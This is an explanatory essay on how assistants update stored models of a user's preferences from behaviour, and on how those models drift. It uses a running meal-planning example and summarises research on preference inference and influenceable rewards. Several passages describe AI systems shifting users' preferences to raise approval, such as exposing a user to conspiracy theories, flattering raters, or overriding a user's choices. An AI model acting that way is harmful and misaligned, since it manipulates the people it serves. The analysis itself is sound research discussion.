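# Updating a model of a user's preferences from everyday behaviour, and the risk that it drifts from what the user wants

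## What a preference representation is and how behaviour changes it

Many computer systems adapt to their users. Recommenders on shopping and film sites have long done this, and household robots and assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language) now do it too. Such a system can keep a preference representation, which is a stored, general summary of what its user prefers, and revise it as new evidence arrives. Some of the evidence is explicit feedback, meaning a rating, correction or statement that the user gives to inform the system. Much of the rest is everyday behaviour, meaning the purchases, edits and messages that people produce for purposes other than informing the system.

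For example, Ruth normally cooks at home and prefers to. A household assistant plans her meals, orders the groceries and learns from what she does. Ruth catches flu and orders takeaway on five days while she is ill. The assistant could conclude that she now prefers takeaway, that she prefers it when she is ill, or it could conclude nothing about her preferences. All three responses fit the five orders, but they lead to different groceries next week.

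### Why store a summary at all

A stored preference such as "prefers home cooking" gives the assistant direct guidance in new circumstances, such as a week in a rented flat with an unfamiliar kitchen. If the assistant kept only a log of dinners and their dates, it would avoid misreading the user's preferences but would lack that guidance.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the benefit of inferring preferences explicitly in simulated homes. Models received three records of a person's earlier behaviour and then a vague instruction, such as preparing an apple, in a new scene. They either planned directly from the records or first wrote down the preference they had inferred and planned from that sentence. The score counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's plan into the correct one. For GPT-5.5, working from written action logs,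 writing down the preference reduced the count from 14.00 to 7.45, and supplying the true preference reduced it to 4.96. Weaker models gained less, and one gained almost nothing. Asking a model to think about the preference without writing it down brought much of the improvement, so the result is better evidence for inferring a general preference from behaviour than for storing it in any particular form. The models inferred each preference afresh instead of maintaining it over months.

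Evidence from real people is more mixed. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) tested models on Change My View, a Reddit forum whose members mark the replies that changed their minds. The models had to pick out those replies. Averaged over four ranking scores, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.58 with no personalisation, 26.88 when given the member's recent exchanges, 27.07 when given a written summary of the member, and 31.24 when extra weights were trained on the member's history. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, did worse with either kind of text than with none. Abstraction therefore helped mainly when it was stored in weights, and most when the model was trained on the same task it was tested on.

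Giving the model more text doesn't solve the problem either. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 61.75% to 59.5% when the number of preferences in the model's input rose from 5 to 25. The drop is small, and because the added items were already preferences, the result is only indirect evidence about logs.

A summary drops the circumstances behind the behaviour, so "Orders takeaway often" no longer shows that the user had the flu. Some designs therefore keep links to the evidence. *QUMem* (2026) abstracts decision principles from concrete choices and links each principle to the exchanges that support it. *BehaviorMem* (2026), which works on shopping histories, separates recorded facts from inferred claims and long-term tendencies from recent needs. It also gives every claim a confidence level and references to the behaviour behind it. An assistant could later use such links to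 find that all five orders fell in one week.

### Three forms of representation

The oldest form is a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose the assistant describes every meal by features x₁, x₂ and so on (effort, cost, freshness) and gives each feature a weight w₁, w₂ and so on. It scores a meal as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and proposes the meal with the highest score. If people chose the features, anyone can understand what the weights mean. Many recommenders instead learn the whole vector from past interactions, so its individual numbers don't correspond to named features.

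A user adapter puts the summary inside a language model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A language model has a very large set of weights that determine how probable it makes each next word. For each example, the training program measures how improbable the model made the actual text, then shifts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. It repeats this many times. A user adapter confines those shifts to a small set of extra weights, one set per user, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. The training examples for Ruth's adapter might be her old meal plans and messages to the assistant.

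A written preference record summarises the user's preferences in sentences that the system can retrieve and place in the model's input. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of a user, Sarah, whose record reads "prefers code examples over prose explanations".

| Form | To inspect it | To correct it | To undo an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of weights | Easy with named features, hard with learned ones | Change a named weight; otherwise supply new behaviour or retrain | Restore a saved copy |
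| User adapter | Test what the model produces | Train again, at some risk to earlier learning | Remove the adapter or restore an earlier version |
| Written preference record | Read it | Edit the sentence | Delete the sentence or restore the old one |

These differences matter when the assistant is wrong about Ruth's preferences. With a vector learned from interactions, she would have to change what she cooks to correct the mistake, because users would have to change their interaction history significantly to get different recommendations, as *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) points out. With a readable profile, she could delete the wrong inference, which is the kind of edit that *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes. Researchers call such a profile "scrutable". In *On Natural Language User Profiles for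 Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), a summary is scrutable to the extent that it lets people understand their recommendations and correct or update the summary.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates stores outside the model best for tracing and deleting what they hold, and weights worst. Information learned in weights is hard to locate, so removing it may require retraining. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier learning. Adapters partly address these problems because, as *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes, an operator can add, remove or roll them back without changing the base model. But rollback affects the whole adapter, so returning Ruth's adapter to the version from before the flu also discards everything it has learned since.

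Storing preferences as text also has drawbacks. A sentence has no effect unless the system retrieves it at the right moment. If the sentence is deleted but the log of orders remains, the system can produce it again the next time it processes the log. According to *MAPLE*, most production systems combine several forms of representation. Editing the text can therefore leave the same preference in an adapter.

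### The update loop

The cycle is the same whatever form the representation takes. The assistant observes a user's action and infers what, if anything, it indicates about the user's preferences. It then revises the representation, acts on the revised version, and observes what the user does next, which starts the cycle again.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) represents the user's true preferences at round t as M*ₜ, which the agent never sees, and the agent's estimate of them as M̂ₜ. The agent makes an error whenever its action differs from the best action under M*ₜ. An empty estimate is the easier problem, since the agent can notice the gap and ask. The paper calls the worse case "confidently wrong". For example, the estimate may say that the user wants Coke when they now want Sprite, and nothing prompts the agent to ask.

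Their own agent gets out of that state through explicit feedback. It asks before acting when its record contains no relevant preference, and the user corrects it afterwards. They prove that if a user's preferences switch K times, an agent that updates after the first error following each switch makes mistakes in proportion to K, provided that no instruction is otherwise ambiguous. Without corrections, an agent's mistakes can grow in proportion to the total number of rounds. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action, whereas Ruth's takeaway order reveals only what she did on Tuesday, so the inference step has to work out the right action from that.

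"Continual" updating means that this loop keeps running after the system goes into use. It may change text, weights or both. *SAGER* (2026), a recommender with a written profile of each user, is an example of updating text. After every new interaction, a language model lists which preferences the choice reinforces, which new ones it reveals and which it weakens. The instructions favour reinforcement because a single interaction rarely overturns a long-term pattern. This would protect Ruth's record from the first takeaway order. Five orders are harder to guard against, because if the assistant treats each one as separate evidence, the small weakenings add up even though all the orders have the same cause.

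For an update in weights, take Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, who fine-tune a user adapter period by period and select which of the user's new texts to train on. Each text receives the score

S = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + α log p_base

where p_adapter is the probability of the text under the model with the current adapter, p_base its probability under the plain model, and α a constant. The score is high when the adapter does not yet predict the text well and the text is still well-formed by the plain model's standards. The highest-scoring share goes into training, and texts that the updated adapter still predicts badly go into a separate store for later retrieval. Kim and Kim want to capture real change and filter out noise. Yet messages from Ruth's sick week would probably score high, being unusual for her and perfectly ordinary as language. The formula separates the new from the garbled.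 Whether the new will last is another matter.

### Rival explanations of a surprising action

By the fifth order, Ruth's preference may have changed for good, because the illness introduced her to a restaurant she likes better than her own cooking. Or her preference may depend on context, and she wants takeaway whenever she is ill and home cooking otherwise. The order could also be one-off behaviour caused by a passing circumstance, and so a poor guide to her later choices. She may have pressed the repeat-order button by mistake. Or the assistant may have caused the order by moving takeaway menus to the top of the screen after the first one and letting the groceries run out.

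Some of these can be told apart only over time. The sick week alone can't show whether the user has a context-dependent preference or the behaviour was a one-off, but the next illness might. Liang and colleagues illustrate a related confusion with a user called Kate. On the first day she drinks Coke. On the second the agent brings Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third it brings tea, but her preference has changed to coffee. The two mistakes look the same from outside, and the agent can tell that the first was a matter of context only because Kate mentioned being sleepy.

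*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes the same problem in conversation. A user recorded as liking detailed technical explanations seems to want short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be sarcastic after a long answer. The paper's system keeps stable, contextual and transient claims in separate layers and chooses among six responses: keep the existing entry, add a new one, narrow the old one to a context, revise it, hold the new claim back until more evidence arrives, or ask. It asks when its probabilities over the six are spread too evenly, with a threshold set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. For Ruth, narrowing would give "home cooking, except when ill", which a system that can only keep or overwrite entries could not record.

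Definitions of a lasting preference differ on this point. *EpiPersona* (2026) instructs a model to look for "stable" preferences, which reflect a person's enduring character, values or identity and rarely change with the situation, and to return nothing if it finds none. Allowing the model to return nothing is valuable, but the definition excludes "takeaway when ill", which could hold every time Ruth is ill. It is more useful to call a preference durable if it holds across many occasions, even if only in a certain context.

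*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) classed only 1% of 1,554 trajectories of interest from real users' activity as short bursts, to be treated as episodes unless later evidence reinforces them. This doesn't show that passing episodes are rare, because the sample consisted of sustained trajectories and so probably excluded most passing interests. Actions also don't always reflect a settled preference. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites psychological research in which people partly construct their preferences in context and change them with experience, roles and life events. This limits what behaviour can reveal about what people want.

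The system's own influence poses a different problem, because the assistant then helps to produce the evidence it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this influence to the standard mathematics of decision-making. Ordinarily a system's action a changes the state of the world s, and one fixed function scores the result. The paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs, emotions), and a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) under which the action changes both the world and the person. In its worked example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, but it turns him into someone who scores later exposures at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total score always exposes him. The numbers are invented,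 and other numbers could remove the effect. But the example shows that a system can do this without malice or any misreading of Bob, by maximising the sum of his approval at each moment.

### Two things called drift

Preference change is a real, lasting change in the person. Model drift is movement of the preference representation away from what the user wants, whether or not the user has changed. In the notation above, preference change moves M*, and model drift moves M̂ away from M*. If Ruth recovers and returns to her stove while the assistant's record now favours takeaway, the model has drifted but her preferences have not changed. If she becomes a vegetarian and the record still lists her chicken recipes, her preferences have changed and the record is stale. Faster updating would correct the stale record sooner, but it would also have shifted the record further towards takeaway during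 the week she had flu.

The literature uses "drift" for several different things. Liang and colleagues use "preference drift" to mean a change in M*. Kim and Kim also use the phrase for change in the user, though they don't assume that every difference over time in a user's writing is a preference change. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift purely from behaviour, using how far the mix of product categories shifts between neighbouring time windows, how much the average rating varies, and what fraction of items is new to the user. By that measure, five days of takeaway could count as drift even if Ruth's tastes never changed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* uses the word for the degradation of a model's stored internal states as it reads and rewrites them. A claim that a method "handles drift" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of drift is meant.

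A user's momentary choice can differ from their endorsed preference, which is what they would say they want on reflection. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that follows this behaviour will supply them, while one that aims to help the learner learn might offer hints. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the user's explicit instructions conflict. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A representation that predicts her orders perfectly could still have drifted from what she endorses, and an evaluation that counts only correct predictions would not detect the drift.

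### One user or everybody

In per-user updating, Ruth's behaviour changes only Ruth's representation. In pooled updating, a company gathers behaviour or ratings from many users and trains a shared model on them for everyone. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes a mixed design, a conversational recommender with one memory for the individual's attitudes and another for knowledge gathered across users.

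The distinction affects whether a finding applies to a single user's record, since much of the evidence on systems that learn from their users concerns pooled updates. In a pool, Ruth's five orders have little effect among millions of others, and unrelated accidents tend to cancel out. Her own record contains nobody else's data to dilute them. Tendencies that many users share survive pooling, and the update then applies them to everyone. Ziems and colleagues call it well established that aligning models to human preferences can worsen sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. A pooled update that makes a model more flattering shows that learning from approval can go wrong, but not how often a system updating a single user's record will treat a week of flu as a change of taste.

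## What behaviour can and cannot show about a person's wants

The inference step in the update loop has to work out what Ruth wants from what she did. The simplest rule, which economists call revealed preference, is that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show their preferences. This works for someone who knows what she wants, acts on it and keeps wanting the same things. Real users make mistakes, have conflicting wants, and change what they want, sometimes because of the system that is tracking them.

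### Different wants behind the same actions

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models these separately. A reward function R represents what she wants by assigning a number to every action in every situation. A decision procedure D, which the paper calls a "planner", contains all her skill, habits and biases. It turns R into a policy π, a rule for what she does in each situation. An observer sees only the resulting policy, D(R) = π.

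They then assume the easiest case for the observer, who knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Watching the person for longer cannot resolve any uncertainty that remains.

Take Ruth, who cooks when she is well and orders takeaway when she is ill. Here are two accounts of her, with the value she puts on each option.

| Account | Cook when well | Order when well | Cook when ill | Order when ill | How she decides |
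|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always takes the option she values more |
| Lapse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more when well, but orders takeaway when ill, whatever its value |

Ruth would behave the same way under both accounts. If the comfort account is right, the assistant should have the takeaway menu ready the next time she has a temperature, but if the lapse account is right, it should help her fill the freezer with her own soup before winter.

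The general theorem has a one-line proof. Any reward function can be paired with a procedure D that ignores it and returns the observed policy π. That pair fits the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Nor can an assistant protect itself by acting cautiously. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result showing that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

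Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair (D, R). Running D on R gives Ruth's policy, so no pair that fits her can be much shorter than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly any longer, because a programmer could build them from her policy with a line or two of extra code. In one, Ruth values nothing, and D is just a list of what she does. In another, she values precisely whatever she does at each moment and maximises it perfectly. In a third, she hates precisely what she does and picks the worst option every time.

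Sensible accounts have a similar problem. Suppose that in one account Ruth loves home cooking. If we reverse the sign of every value in R and add an instruction to D to reverse the signs back before deciding, we get an account in which she loathes home cooking and systematically fails to avoid it. Her behaviour is the same in both accounts, and the second program is a few symbols longer.

These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Ruth is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, that the accounts people would find reasonable are considerably longer than the absurd ones, so favouring simplicity would mean choosing an absurd one. They argue for this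 but don't prove it. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The argument is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed accounts are enough to prevent a simplicity rule from singling out one account.

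Watching Ruth in more situations would not by itself settle what she wants. It would resolve some older ambiguities, because an observer who can assume that a person always acts optimally can narrow down her reward function by seeing her in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show why the assumption matters. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Maybe she wants his money and judges from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or maybe she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he holds one of the few hands that beat hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites. In practice, anyone could tell which is right by watching Alice when she knows what Bob holds. But that observer would be assuming that Alice usually does what serves her aims when she has the facts, and her behaviour alone can't establish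 that.

The theorem matters less for a program that only predicts Ruth's next order, because the comfort and lapse accounts make identical predictions. Confusing the two accounts does harm when a system acts on her behalf, because they then call for different actions.

### What assumptions and statements cost

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong. In response to their own theorem, they propose that designers find a small set of these "normative assumptions" and build it in. For Ruth, a designer might assume that illness weakens her ability to act on her preferences. That alone doesn't decide between the two accounts, because her choices when well don't show what she values when ill. The designer would also need to assume that the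 value of home cooking doesn't change with her health. Together, the two assumptions favour the lapse account.

Wrong assumptions about how people choose produce confident mistakes. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", under which people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether Ruth values home cooking one unit more than takeaway or one unit less. If she values it more, she orders takeaway with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If she values it less, the probability is about 0.73. Each order therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers takeaway by e, about 2.7, and five orders multiply them by e⁵, about 148. This calculation treats the five orders as independent. If the flu would have made her order takeaway on all five days whichever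 she preferred, the odds should not change at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work on models of human error that fail because people deviate from rationality systematically, so their repeated poor choices mislead the inference. For example, a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit looks like someone who prefers to smoke.

A model of Ruth's errors also gives the assistant a reason to overrule her. If it is sure that she orders takeaway out of weakness, it can serve her supposed preferences better by blocking the order. Armstrong and Mindermann show in their formal setting that an agent maximising the reward of an imperfectly rational person gains by taking over that person's choices where it can. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not represent self-determination, so losing it does not count against that gain. Any designer who relies on assumptions about error would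 need to add a penalty for that loss.

The assistant could also ask. If Ruth says she would rather have cooked, this favours the lapse account. But her answer is also behaviour, and relying on it means assuming that she knows what she wants and reports it accurately. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) point out that the way of asking strongly affects the answer. People may prefer different options depending on whether the question describes them as gains or losses, and on when it is asked. On the third day of flu Ruth may say that takeaway is exactly what she wants, and a week later that she wishes she had eaten soup. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether to count the most recent preference or some average over a day, a week or a year, and find no settled answer. Still, what Ruth says can help the assistant choose between the two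 accounts when her orders fit both, so it is worth having if the assistant treats it as fallible.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a specific kind of human error and works out how much a platform could learn from behaviour if that assumption were correct. It compares an online platform to the host of a party whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone moves the bowl. A host who refills the bowl because it is nearly empty could make things worse, although refilling a bowl of salad would be fine. The platform in the model has no commercial motive and is designed to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only what they do.

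Each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. Suppose Ruth's assistant shows her cooking videos after dinner, and treats long sessions as a sign that she likes them. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of a video to her reflective system, for as long as she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time one video takes, so an interesting video has an average net value of v̄ − W.
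- q is the probability, after each video, that her reflective system still wants more. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and later videos are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive system. When it does, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Her session has two phases. While she is still interested, she watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q), and each of these videos brings her v̄ − W on average. Once her reflective system has had enough, she keeps watching only while the impulsive one holds her. That adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) videos, each costing her W and giving nothing back. Therefore

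expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where utility means value as her reflective system judges it. There is one more condition. The reflective system decides whether to open the videos at all, and it looks ahead. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away, and both length and utility are zero.

Let W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.8, so that an interesting video has a net value of 0.5 and her interest lasts five videos on average.

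| Moreishness p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 9 if she watches, 0 if she foresees the result | −1.5 if she watches, 0 if she stays away |

A user would start the nine-video session in the last row only if she failed to account for the four videos she would watch after losing interest. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users estimate their expected utility correctly, so in their model she would never start. If an assistant made its videos steadily more moreish in that model, her sessions would lengthen from 5 to 7.5 videos and then stop altogether. Until they stopped, the longer sessions would have looked like success, even as her benefit fell from 2.5 to zero.

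The assistant can't avoid this by watching session length more closely. Suppose a change to the feed lengthens the average session from five videos to six. It may have raised p from 0 to 0.5, which lowers Ruth's utility from 2.5 to 1.5, or it may have kept the videos interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 5/6, which increases her utility to 3. A record of every session's length would distinguish these two feeds, but it wouldn't distinguish all feeds. Because the two phases contribute to session length in the same mathematical way, a feed with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 produces exactly the same distribution of lengths as one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, provided the second feed's videos are valuable enough for her to open it at all.

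Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since what grips the impulsive system may also please the reflective one. Suppose each video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 1.5 + p, with W and q as before. Ruth then benefits most, by about 4.0, at p ≈ 0.55, where her sessions last about 6.2 videos. The longest sessions she would still agree to last about 11.9 videos, at p ≈ 0.87, and leave her with no benefit. Lengthening her sessions increases her benefit up to about 6.2 videos and reduces it after that.

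Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, the content that maximises engagement is nearly the best for the user. When the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it either is more moreish than the best content or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

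A platform could collect other evidence to find out whether users stay because they value the content, because they find it hard to stop, or both. It could ask users how satisfied they were after a session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. The platform could also check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit, or insert breaks to give users a chance to reflect. Someone who is still interested will carry on after a break, so if many people leave straight away, they were probably watching on impulse.

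All of these methods have drawbacks. Surveys produce far less data than clicks and viewing times, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn how far to trust engagement, rather than as the main thing the system optimises. Inferring anything from a break requires an assumption about how breaks affect people, which can't be drawn from the data alone. A platform that tried to minimise regret could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away. Lyngs and colleagues raise a further doubt in an invented conversation between technology executives. One proposes minimising the regret that users feel when they look back over their activities, and another objects that nobody knows whether those users would have regretted the alternative even more.

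Kleinberg and colleagues also make a value judgement in their model by treating the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones and the impulsive system's as an obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann call for normative assumptions of this sort, and this one is reasonable for someone who can't stop scrolling. It is less obviously right for Ruth on the sofa with a fever, whose wish for noodles may deserve as much respect as her general view that she ought to cook.

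### When the system can change what the user wants

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user's preferences as fixed, so watching videos never changes what the user enjoys. Carroll and colleagues allow preferences to change. To isolate the difficulty this causes, they assume the system has complete information about every reward function the person could come to have and how its own actions would move the person from one to another. The only remaining problem is which of those reward functions the system should serve.

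They define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of possible situations in the world, Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and A is the set of actions the system can take. T is the rule from Bob's example for how an action changes both the world and the person. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores the step from situation s_t to s_{t+1} as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. A person in one cognitive state can therefore have a firm opinion about what the system should do when she is in another, as people do when they ask a friend to wake them early even if they complain.

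To say what the best behaviour is, a designer has to choose whose scores to add up. Over H steps, the three obvious choices are

- initial preferences: the sum of R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores every step as the person would have at the start
- current preferences: the sum of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores each step as she does at the time
- final preferences: the sum of R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores every step as she does at the end.

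In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She is energised after a nudge and tired after being left alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies those scores even to times when she is tired. She starts tired, and the trainer plans three steps ahead.

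| Whose scores count | Nudge every time | Never nudge | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana at the start | −300 | +30 | Leave her alone |
| Diana at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 | Nudge |
| Diana at the end | +300 | +30 | Nudge |

Judging by Diana's initial preferences keeps her in the state she was in when the trainer learned them. If it learns them while she is tired, it never disturbs her again. If it learns them while she is energised, it keeps nudging her for ever, and if she later becomes tired for some other reason, it pushes her to become energised again over her objections. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Measuring her preferences again from time to time may not solve the problem, because a person who has been kept in one state may just confirm that she likes it.

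Scoring by Diana's current preferences rewards the trainer for changing her, because one bad score leads to two good ones. Scoring by her final preferences rewards this even more strongly. If the trainer has only one step to plan, nudging her earns +100 under final preferences and leaving her alone earns +10, because the score depends on what she prefers after the trainer has acted.

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also move him away from the state in which he formed them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that followed his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

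Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing methods, with some simplification. Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period come closest to using current preferences, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. A system that learns a fixed model of what someone likes and then optimises for it comes closest to using initial preferences. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles using final preferences, so it can reward flattering the rater or hiding information from them.

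### Attempts to avoid the choice

Using a single reward function that treats Diana's mood as one more fact about the world does not remove the problem. The engineer still has to decide how much reward to assign to a nudge that Diana objects to when tired but would approve of when energised. Basing the reward on her mood at the time is the current-preferences rule again, and basing it on anything else only makes the engineer's choice less visible.

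Planning only one step ahead may avoid some kinds of influence, because many take time to raise a system's score. Diana's current-preferences score favours nudging her when she is tired only from the third step onwards. A trainer that planned one step ahead would leave her alone when tired and keep nudging her when energised, so she would stay in whichever state it found her. Short planning also encourages influence that raises the score immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and a system planning one step ahead can't take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

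They compare eight objectives in all. One uses the preferences the person would have developed if the system had never existed. This avoids locking in her current preferences, but it also means the system doesn't try to help her improve them beyond what she would have reached without it. Another treats a single set of preferences as authoritative, such as those she would have with more knowledge and fewer biases. This is close to an endorsed preference, and it works if the designer picks the right set. But the designer must then find out what those preferences are, which brings back all the difficulties of inferring preferences and asking about them.

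Their own proposal is more cautious. The system may depart from doing nothing only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This would permit a lot of useful help that all of Diana's selves agree on. They disagree about the nudges, so the only permitted plan there is to leave her alone. The rule also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing". This is fairly easy for a trainer that sends messages, but harder for an assistant that already buys Ruth's groceries, because if it stops, she has no food in the house and is more likely to order takeaway.

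Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as the one about Bob and the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her but would be appalled by a system that did the same to Bob. Since the numbers are identical, no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate them, particularly if it included what people think about being changed. Diana may welcome becoming someone who likes exercise, while Bob would be horrified at what he was turning into. Their framework has no direct way to express such attitudes, and they suggest adding one. This seems to be the most promising approach for an assistant, since it can ask people how they would like to change but can't infer the answer from approval it produced itself.

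θ also covers more than preferences. Hunger, tiredness and false beliefs all affect how a person scores an action, and existing methods for learning reward functions don't separate them from lasting tastes. After breakfast Ruth doesn't want a second breakfast, but no one would say her preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues leave open which shifts should count as changes in reward, but a system that updates a preference representation has to decide whether to record Ruth's flu as a change in her or as a fact about that week.

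### More of the same data

Suppose Ruth catches flu in each of the next four winters and orders takeaway every time. The assistant can be nearly certain that she orders takeaway when ill, but it has learned nothing about whether she wants to, because she would be expected to place the same orders whether takeaway is a comfort or a lapse.

The assistant could learn more by offering Ruth a portion of her own soup from the freezer alongside the takeaway menu the next time she is ill, so that both take the same effort. If she chooses the soup, her earlier orders probably had more to do with the effort of cooking than with a taste for takeaway. This still assumes that illness lowers her energy without affecting her judgement, but that is a much weaker assumption than that every order shows what she wants. The assistant could also ask her when she is well what she would like it to do when she is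 ill, although this would put what she wants when well ahead of what she wants when ill.

Until it has evidence of this kind, the assistant can record the pattern without explaining it. Her orders support the note "orders takeaway when ill", which is enough to predict her dinners next winter. Changing the note to "prefers takeaway when ill" adds a claim about what she wants, and if later updates build on that claim, the assistant may start bringing up the takeaway menu before she asks.

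## How quickly a preference estimate should forget

Suppose the assistant summarises Ruth's dinners in one number, p, which estimates how often she wants home cooking. After each dinner it updates the number:

p(t) = γp(t−1) + (1−γ)x(t)

where x(t) is 1 if she cooked dinner t and 0 if she ordered takeaway, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a dinner from k dinners ago the weight (1−γ)γᵏ, so old evidence fades by the same fraction each time. That fraction, 1−γ, is the forgetting rate.

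Suppose p is 0.8 when Ruth falls ill. Each takeaway multiplies p by γ, so after five takeaways p is 0.8γ⁵, which is 0.47 if γ = 0.9 and 0.76 if γ = 0.99. An assistant that plans takeaway whenever p is below 0.5 will therefore plan it for a recovered Ruth if γ = 0.9, but not if γ = 0.99. Now suppose instead that the first takeaway marked a lasting change, and Ruth orders takeaway every night from then on. Then p falls below 0.5 after 5 dinners if γ = 0.9, but only after 47, nearly seven weeks, if γ = 0.99.

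| γ | p after five takeaways | Takeaways until p is below 0.5 | Ordinary fluctuation in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 5 | ±0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 10 | ±0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 47 | ±0.03 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of p, √(0.16(1−γ)/(1+γ)), for someone whose preference never changes and who cooks each night with probability 0.8. An estimate that forgets quickly fluctuates more, even when flu doesn't interrupt the person's cooking.

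The middle row looks like a good compromise, since p holds up through the flu and still responds to a real change within ten dinners, though it would fail in a ten-night illness. No formula can avoid this problem if dinners are its only evidence. On the fifth night, an illness and a lasting change have produced the same record, so any rule based only on that record must treat them alike. A rule that ignores every run of five takeaways will therefore get at least six dinners wrong after a sudden and complete change.

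### Step size in a vector of weights

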